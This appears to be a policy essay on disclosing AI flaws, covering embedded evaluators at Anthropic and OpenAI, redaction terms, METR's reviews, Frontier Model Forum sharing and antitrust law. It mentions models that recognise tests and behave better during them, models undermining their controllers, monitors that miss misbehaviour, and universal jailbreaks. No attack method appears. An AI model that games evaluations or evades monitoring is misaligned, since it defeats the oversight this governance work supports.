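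Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form shows only the questions relevant to a case. Some security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the problems that came up. Most of the organizations were in North America and Europe, so the form may suit finders elsewhere less well.

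A finder who completes the form gets a file in a standard format that software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, and the finder chooses among them. The tool is designed to then send the report to all the chosen recipients, through direct links to their systems or by email. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports on a central server, which would be a large target for thieves.

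When the tool was released, its demo sent reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. For the rest, the finder gets a list of recipients and a file to send them. This saves some writing, but the finder still has to locate the right inbox at each developer. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

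The link to CERT/CC may be the most valuable part of FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC's experts can review a report, work out who else is affected and arrange disclosure with all of them. They can also give the flaw an identifier in the public catalogue that security teams already follow. CERT/CC can't force a developer to fix anything, but a company may find an established coordinator harder to ignore than an email from a stranger.

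Finders of jailbreaks should check the recipients that FLARE-AI suggests. It handles biased answers and privacy leaks as well as jailbreaks, and it preselects incident databases along with developers. A public database is a sensible place to report a chatbot that has given someone bad medical advice, but a finder with a working universal jailbreak should deselect every public database and send the method only to the affected developers and a coordinator until the embargo ends.

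## What outside evaluators may publish

Anyone who finds a jailbreak in a public model can decide whether to publish it. But evaluators need a company's permission to test an unreleased model or read its training records, and in return the company usually wants some control over what they publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices on such terms.

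### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such tests miss. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, so a badly behaved model could do serious damage inside the company first. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual during it.

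Companies gain too, because outsiders can vouch for safety claims that the companies can't fully document in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows evaluators the private evidence and relies on them to publish reasoned conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share.

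### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions, which it has said will be narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators, who include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

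"Narrow" is open to interpretation. METR had already started a study at Anthropic in August, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the terms for publishing it. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

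### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

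Each evaluator has an agreed subject. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the people who control them, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

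Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That doesn't make the work less useful, but readers shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

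The table compares the three sets of terms that the evaluators have described in most detail.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication | What readers can learn about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered to the findings |
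| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affected Apollo's conclusions and readers' ability to check them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | Whether the limits meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

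OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. A delay is sensible for a flaw that somebody could exploit, but harder to justify for a general conclusion, such as that a company's tests are too weak to support its safety claims. Attackers gain little from such a conclusion, and the public may need it while the model is in use.

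Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction, which applies to models that companies use internally before the public can see them. Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluators is that severe risks can arise at this stage. If Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its users, it can't publish the result, although it could look for the same behaviour in a released model and publish that. OpenAI has agreed to send the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can order changes, but the public will have to trust it to act.

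### Who decides on a redaction

Anthropic decides what its outside evaluators may publish. METR can tell readers about a redaction but can't overrule it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes Anthropic's rights in METR's study as unilateral.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, and OpenAI has the right to request redactions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the board committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of OpenAI's governing structure, so a reader who doubts OpenAI would find an outside arbitrator more convincing.

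Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee says in a discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team tested only 40 examples of a behaviour, while an internal document implies that it tested 400. Apollo can report the discrepancy if it can find the test records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the lower number. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

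The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or an engineer's honest mistake as fact. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they contradict the official account, which is also when the company has the strongest motive not to confirm what they said. An employee may also hesitate to speak if OpenAI could work out from a request for confirmation who had talked. Apollo could reduce this problem by asking for the underlying records instead of asking OpenAI to confirm a particular person's remark.

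A company can also limit a report by cutting part of the investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, and readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it. Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI refuses, which would reveal similar cases.

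### METR's October review

On October 20, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

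In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR that their best guess was to agree with Anthropic's risk assessment, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

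METR read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

The review corrects that impression, but readers can't tell whether METR saw two minor lapses or a long series of serious ones, or whether another expert would have found the examples equally worrying. And if Anthropic thinks METR overreacted, it can't show why without publishing the examples.

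There may be a good reason to withhold details of what a monitor missed, since they could help somebody evade it. Anthropic also left some embarrassing information in its public report. According to the commentary, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice earlier. But a reader can't tell from one disclosed failure how serious the undisclosed ones are.

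Jurkovic and colleagues did their review under terms that predated the October announcement. They had access only to the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, they made small changes to wording and method but didn't change their conclusions. The only information lost was what Anthropic redacted from its own report.

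### What Anthropic removed in November

METR had much better access for its study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

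Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's published analysis of benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, but readers can't see most of the other evidence behind the figure METR settled on, which was about two.

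According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster. This reason may be sincere, since Conjecture's secrecy policy rests on the same worry, but such details are also worth a lot of money. Outsiders can't tell whether a borderline redaction protects the public or the business, and the same is true of the training data that the Frontier Model Forum would keep private.

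*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two for its research overall was plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

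The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. These details can matter when a company uses such a threshold to decide whether it needs stronger precautions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

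METR needed inside access to make that comparison, but it was not free to publish everything others would need to check the estimate of two. Readers got a better-informed judgment than an outsider could have produced, though they can only partly follow the reasoning behind it.

### Whether readers can rely on the evaluator

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that private judgment is a poor basis for safety standards at this stage. An auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass that test. Other researchers need to see the evidence when experts don't yet agree on what it means.

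Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also objects to the evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works at Constellation alongside some AI company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

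The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But METR's record gives some reason to trust the arrangement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and wrote that the report didn't adequately support it. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". When Anthropic prepared changes, METR published its original review alongside the updated one, so readers could see what it had thought before the corrections.

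METR has also disclosed its incentives. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it used free computing credits. One team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. That pressure may be hard to see in any one report, because a company can honour every agreement and still invite a less critical evaluator next time. OpenAI already approves the individual Transluce employees who will work in its offices.

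### Testing without inside access

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four named models, which gives customers, journalists and governments a useful way to compare companies. They can't compare METR's findings at Anthropic with Transluce's at OpenAI this way, because the two evaluators are asking different questions and have different access. The low prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also put pressure on their developers without revealing how to carry out an attack. But they create an attention hazard, because someone who wants to misuse a model learns which ones to try first. Evaluators therefore have a reason to give developers the attack methods before publishing the ranking, so that the developers can start fixing the weaknesses.

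Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) sets the order of disclosure in advance. For security flaws in public systems, including universal jailbreaks, Transluce generally tells the developer first and waits no longer than 60 days before telling the public. It can agree to extend this deadline if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw. Developers who retaliate against researchers, or who don't offer them a safe harbor, may get no advance notice.

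Transluce would still withhold some details, such as instructions for making a dangerous material, particularly when nobody can fix the system. It may also withhold some of the attack prompts to test a fix later.

The policy allows a binding agreement to override these rules, so they may not apply when Transluce works inside a company. A flaw that could become public within 60 days if Transluce found it from outside could therefore stay private for much longer if Transluce found it while working inside OpenAI. But outside testing can miss problems too. FAR.AI's prices, which measure how well safeguards resist an attacker, don't show whether a company would notice its own model misbehaving internally, the subject of the withheld examples in METR's October review.

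### Marking what is missing

The simplest remedy is to tell readers that something is missing. METR puts a redaction statement at the top of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the text says so. This is somewhat reassuring, provided METR would have been free to write the opposite. In the November study, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

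If a report only marks where evidence was withheld, readers can't tell whether that evidence would strengthen or weaken its conclusions. METR addressed this in its October review by saying that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker. An evaluator could also give two estimates. For example, it might estimate that a company's monitoring would catch 90% of serious incidents based on the public evidence, but 70% based on all the evidence. Readers would learn that the private evidence tripled the expected share of missed incidents, from 10% to 30%, without learning anything about a particular failure. The estimates would be rough, as are the judgments evaluators already express in words.

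METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected, and an exact description of a gap can itself create an attention hazard. Evaluators should at least use the same headings so that readers can compare reports. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

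### A second reader

Another remedy is to let a second independent party read the full text and judge whether the redactions were fair. METR has done this for some of Anthropic's own reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and justification.

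When METR writes the report, it can't also be the second reader, but another evaluator could read the unredacted November study and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports a roughly twofold speed-up and whether the redactions went further than necessary. Ideally, this evaluator should come from outside METR's social circle, because two groups that share an office and an outlook are likely to make the same mistakes.

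Finding a suitable second reader won't be easy. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so even the first reader holds secrets from direct competitors, and each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. OpenAI's program includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. An academic who agreed not to work for a competing developer for a year would be a reasonable second reader, if the company had no veto over the appointment.

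### A date for release

A redaction can also have an expiry date. Transluce's published terms with OpenAI don't set a date for releasing redacted material, so it could stay private forever even if the reason for withholding it disappears within months. The date should depend on why the material was withheld. An example of a monitoring failure could become public once the company has fixed the weakness and someone independent has confirmed the fix. Information about training methods loses its value to competitors as they catch up, so a year would often be enough.

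Companies that want more time, as they sometimes will, should have to give the evaluator a new reason. Otherwise the most embarrassing material will tend to stay secret longest. Late publication is also a poor substitute for prompt publication when a company is deciding whether to release a model. METR's October review already came out three months after the date its conclusion applied to. Releasing the withheld examples a year later would help researchers see whether METR had judged them well, and so how far to trust its next report.

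Somebody has to keep the unredacted text until its release date. METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment, and OpenAI will supply the devices for Transluce's work, so an evaluator may leave without a copy of the evidence. When the report comes out, the developer and evaluator could deposit a sealed copy of the full text with a third party and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. On the release date, readers could use the fingerprint to check that the text was the same one the evaluator had seen.

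## Exchanges among companies and with governments

An evaluator working inside one company may find a weakness that competitors' models share, but its agreement with that company may stop it from warning the competitors. The companies can warn each other directly, and six of them have agreed on terms for doing so.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement by March 2025. Before the agreement, the Forum shared information less formally, notifying researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected.

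The agreement covers three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. "Vulnerabilities" include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and a member might share who is behind an attack or how to recognize it. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, or acting without human control.

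The brief lists nine ways a member may use what it receives, all for safety and security. A member may test its own model for the same flaw, improve its filters, plan for incidents or create training examples that close a known safety gap. It may not use the information to plan a better product. That rule is easy to follow for a jailbreak but harder for a capability result, because an engineer who learns that a competitor's unreleased model has become much better at finding software flaws can't forget it when her company decides what to build next. The brief doesn't explain how anyone would check that members keep to the permitted uses.

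The Forum has also built legal and technical systems to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes them only in general terms.

After a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use prompts", questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. It says the exchanges led to concrete improvements, but gives no example of a member fixing a flaw after another's warning. It also doesn't disclose how many findings members shared, whether one company shared most of them, or how long fixes took. The Forum could publish yearly totals and the typical time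 from warning to fix without helping attackers.

### Who is left out

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and FAR.AI are not members either.

Suppose six companies' models share a flaw, and each company has a 10% chance per month of finding it. A company working alone would wait ten months on average. If the first company to find the flaw immediately warns the others, the average wait falls to:

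1 / (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 2.1 months

If a seventh company with the same flaw and the same chance of finding it joins, its average wait falls from ten months to about 1.9, while the original six gain only about a week. Members therefore have little selfish reason to admit newcomers, even though admitting them would help their users a lot. The calculation also assumes that the companies search independently. If their researchers try the same things, sharing saves less time, and an evaluator who searches differently may help the group more than another large company would.

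Access to warnings from Forum members doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Google is a member, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on FAR.AI's leaderboard. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 also did badly, and SpaceXAI may not hear about jailbreaks that members have already fixed.

The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other companies that build frontier models. It also wants to explore sharing with governments and to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. It has not announced a specific role for non-profit evaluators. One cautious option would be to let them submit findings without receiving any, which would give members more warnings without more people learning about unfixed jailbreaks.

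### Antitrust limits

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as fixing prices. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to violate it. Discussing what an unreleased model can do is more likely to, because it reveals a company's plans to a competitor. Agreeing to delay a release may be illegal even if the motive is safety.

The Just Security article argues that fear of the law deters companies even from useful exchanges. The legal analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case, so a company's lawyers can't simply tell researchers to call their counterparts when they find something. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask officials about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

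The article's best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers have done this to American models on a large scale. Meserole said antitrust concerns had made Forum members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. He is in a good position to know, though Forum members would also benefit from looser antitrust rules. The article was written by people who helped shape the bill it recommends, and it acknowledges that rivalry between the companies may also limit cooperation.

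That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that exchange information about certain severe risks, including help with weapons and loss of human control over AI. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction.

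A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. It would also need internal controls to keep what it received from being used for other purposes. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill does less to protect public scrutiny. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay but would not need its approval, and the department would have to keep the notices secret. The public might never learn that several companies had agreed to hold back a model, or why. Congress could keep the hazardous details secret but require the department to disclose, after each delay ended, that it had happened and how long it lasted.

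Such a law has a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks was not an antitrust problem, and Congress wrote similar protections into law the following year. According to the Just Security article, the law may not have changed much about what companies could share, but it made them far more certain of what was legal.

Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another thought a 1978 Supreme Court ruling might prevent regulators from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In that case, the Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive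 bidding protected safety.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The Trump administration has dismissed the effort as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But the administration was responding to requests for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much bigger step than exchanging jailbreaks.

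The companies disagree about what they need. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists Google as a supporter of the bill. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) suggest in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments could authorize such work.

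Clear guidance is probably enough for jailbreaks, because Forum members already exchange them under current law. Guidance would help smaller companies most, since they have fewer lawyers. But it would not stop a private company from suing, and joint delays carry enough legal risk that companies may not attempt them without a statute.

Congress may not pass an antitrust exemption for AI soon. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in mid-September, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

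### The September 2026 cooperation

Lehane made his remark about the waiver on September 15, when he revealed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems.

The main known result of cooperation among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is a plan for a joint standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Common rules on incidents could make companies' reports easier to compare, but it isn't publicly known whether the three have exchanged any jailbreaks or capability results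 through this cooperation.

The plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, and the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, nobody outside the industry could overrule the new body if it set weak standards or treated a competitor unfairly.

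A Chinese account of the plan, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of assessments, though the body could assess them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then have to meet standards they had little part in writing.

The list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the organizers had not yet approached everyone on their lists. Barnes has relevant expertise, but METR might need certification from the body she would be advising, so she would have to stay out of that decision.

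### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Forum's brief warns against confusing voluntary sharing with two other activities.

| | Voluntary sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments, in any direction | Usually a company, which tells an authority | The affected company, with outside help if needed |
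| What it is for | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

A jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone misuses it belongs in the first column. If an attacker uses the jailbreak to steal data, the company has to stop the attack, whether or not a law requires it to report the theft.

The Forum argues that companies will share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum offers no figures to support it, and its members are the companies that would have to report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect support. It draws on interviews with 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and elsewhere, and finds that companies worry about leaks, lost trade secrets and damage to their reputations when they give information to the government.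 The paper still recommends mandatory reporting, because relying on goodwill can leave officials uninformed.

Whether a legal duty to report incidents discourages companies from warning each other depends on what triggers the duty. Suppose the law requires the fictional company Alder to report a serious incident as soon as it learns of one. Alder then has to report whether or not it warns its competitor, Birch. If the law instead requires a report whenever a company discusses an incident with a competitor, Alder can avoid reporting by keeping quiet. Birch might also refuse to listen if hearing about Alder's incident meant that Birch had to report it. A well-written law would put the duty on the company where the incident happened and would not let warnings between companies trigger it.

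The Forum also worries that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because companies need time to find the cause of an incident. A law could require a brief first notice and a full analysis later. O'Brien and colleagues point to a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. The objection to vague definitions is stronger, because companies that fear penalties may report everything and make the serious cases hard to find.

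The United States is still debating federal reporting duties for AI developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposal to make frontier developers report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the Commerce Department. Each violation would cost $1 million. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 bills, including one with incident reporting and outside audits, had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

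### An early warning system for dangerous capabilities

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. O'Brien and colleagues want governments and companies to hear about a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it. They based their proposal on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, and it works in four steps:

1. A finder discovers the capability and reports it to the model's developer and to a clearinghouse, preferably in the US government.
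2. The clearinghouse judges how serious the report is and decides who should see it.
3. A working group for that type of risk, led by a suitable government agency, checks the finding and plans a response. The Energy Department might lead on nuclear weapons, for example.
4. Defenders carry out the plan. The developer might restrict the model, a DNA company might improve its screening, and an agency might repair vulnerable systems.

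The plan can work if potential attackers don't know about the capability, or if they know but can't access a model that has it. Defenders lose time when the news leaks, when someone steals the model, or when another developer catches up.

In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at attacking critical infrastructure. The company tells the clearinghouse, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result and reports it to the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies and the company then use the model to find and fix flaws. When a hostile country develops a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

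Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it gave selected organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Defenders may not get a whole year, however. Meserole estimated that similar capabilities now appear in foreign models within four to six months. The government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak in a much less orderly way, from Amazon's chief executive. A clearinghouse with technical staff could have checked Amazon's result first, though officials would still have had to decide how to respond.

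*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) estimates that the clearinghouse would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each person would handle about 67 reports a year, which is manageable if most come from a few large developers. If the public could also submit jailbreaks, the total might be much higher. The longer proposal suggests giving priority to known experts, but then a student's important finding could wait behind a company's routine one.

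Some parts of this system now exist.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finders | Company test teams, non-profit evaluators, government institutes and independent testers | One obvious place to report |
| Clearinghouse | The Forum, for its members; CERT/CC, which FLARE-AI can reach | A federal office that collects every serious report and passes it on |
| Working groups | Agencies already responsible for biological, nuclear and cyber risks | A clear lead agency for newer risks, such as AI that resists human control |
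| Defenders | Developers, DNA companies, security firms and agencies | A dependable way to hear about a capability early |

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, a U.S. executive order required developers to send certain test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A newer order asks companies to give the government a voluntary 30-day review before they release a frontier model, according to the Just Security article. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers criticized its "ad-hoc" strategy.

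If Congress doesn't create the government office, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest an independent clearinghouse, possibly at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. Finders who distrust the government might prefer a clearinghouse, but it would have no power to make an agency or developer act, and it might need antitrust protection to pass findings between companies.

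### Sharing among government institutes

A capability that worries one government usually matters to others, since people in many countries use the same models. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their AI institutes would work together on tests for advanced models. O'Brien and colleagues noted that it was still unclear what information the two could legally share. Later that year the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published reports on the results.

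Joint testing is a practical way to share findings, because staff from both countries can see the evidence and question each other's methods. The institutes have made very little public about what they exchange beyond those reports. A company may have given its confidential results to only one government, and may hesitate to do so again if it expects that government to share them with others.

An institute could begin with a general warning, as the Forum's reporting tiers allow, and let its partner test for the ability. The partner might take weeks to confirm something the first institute already knew, so the two should agree in advance when a finding is urgent enough to send the details. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could also use existing channels, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partnership or the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for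 chemical and biological weapons. Countries outside those groups would need another source of warnings.

### SAFE and lessons from incidents

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would be open to a wider range of organizations than the Forum's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft. SAFE is separate from the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

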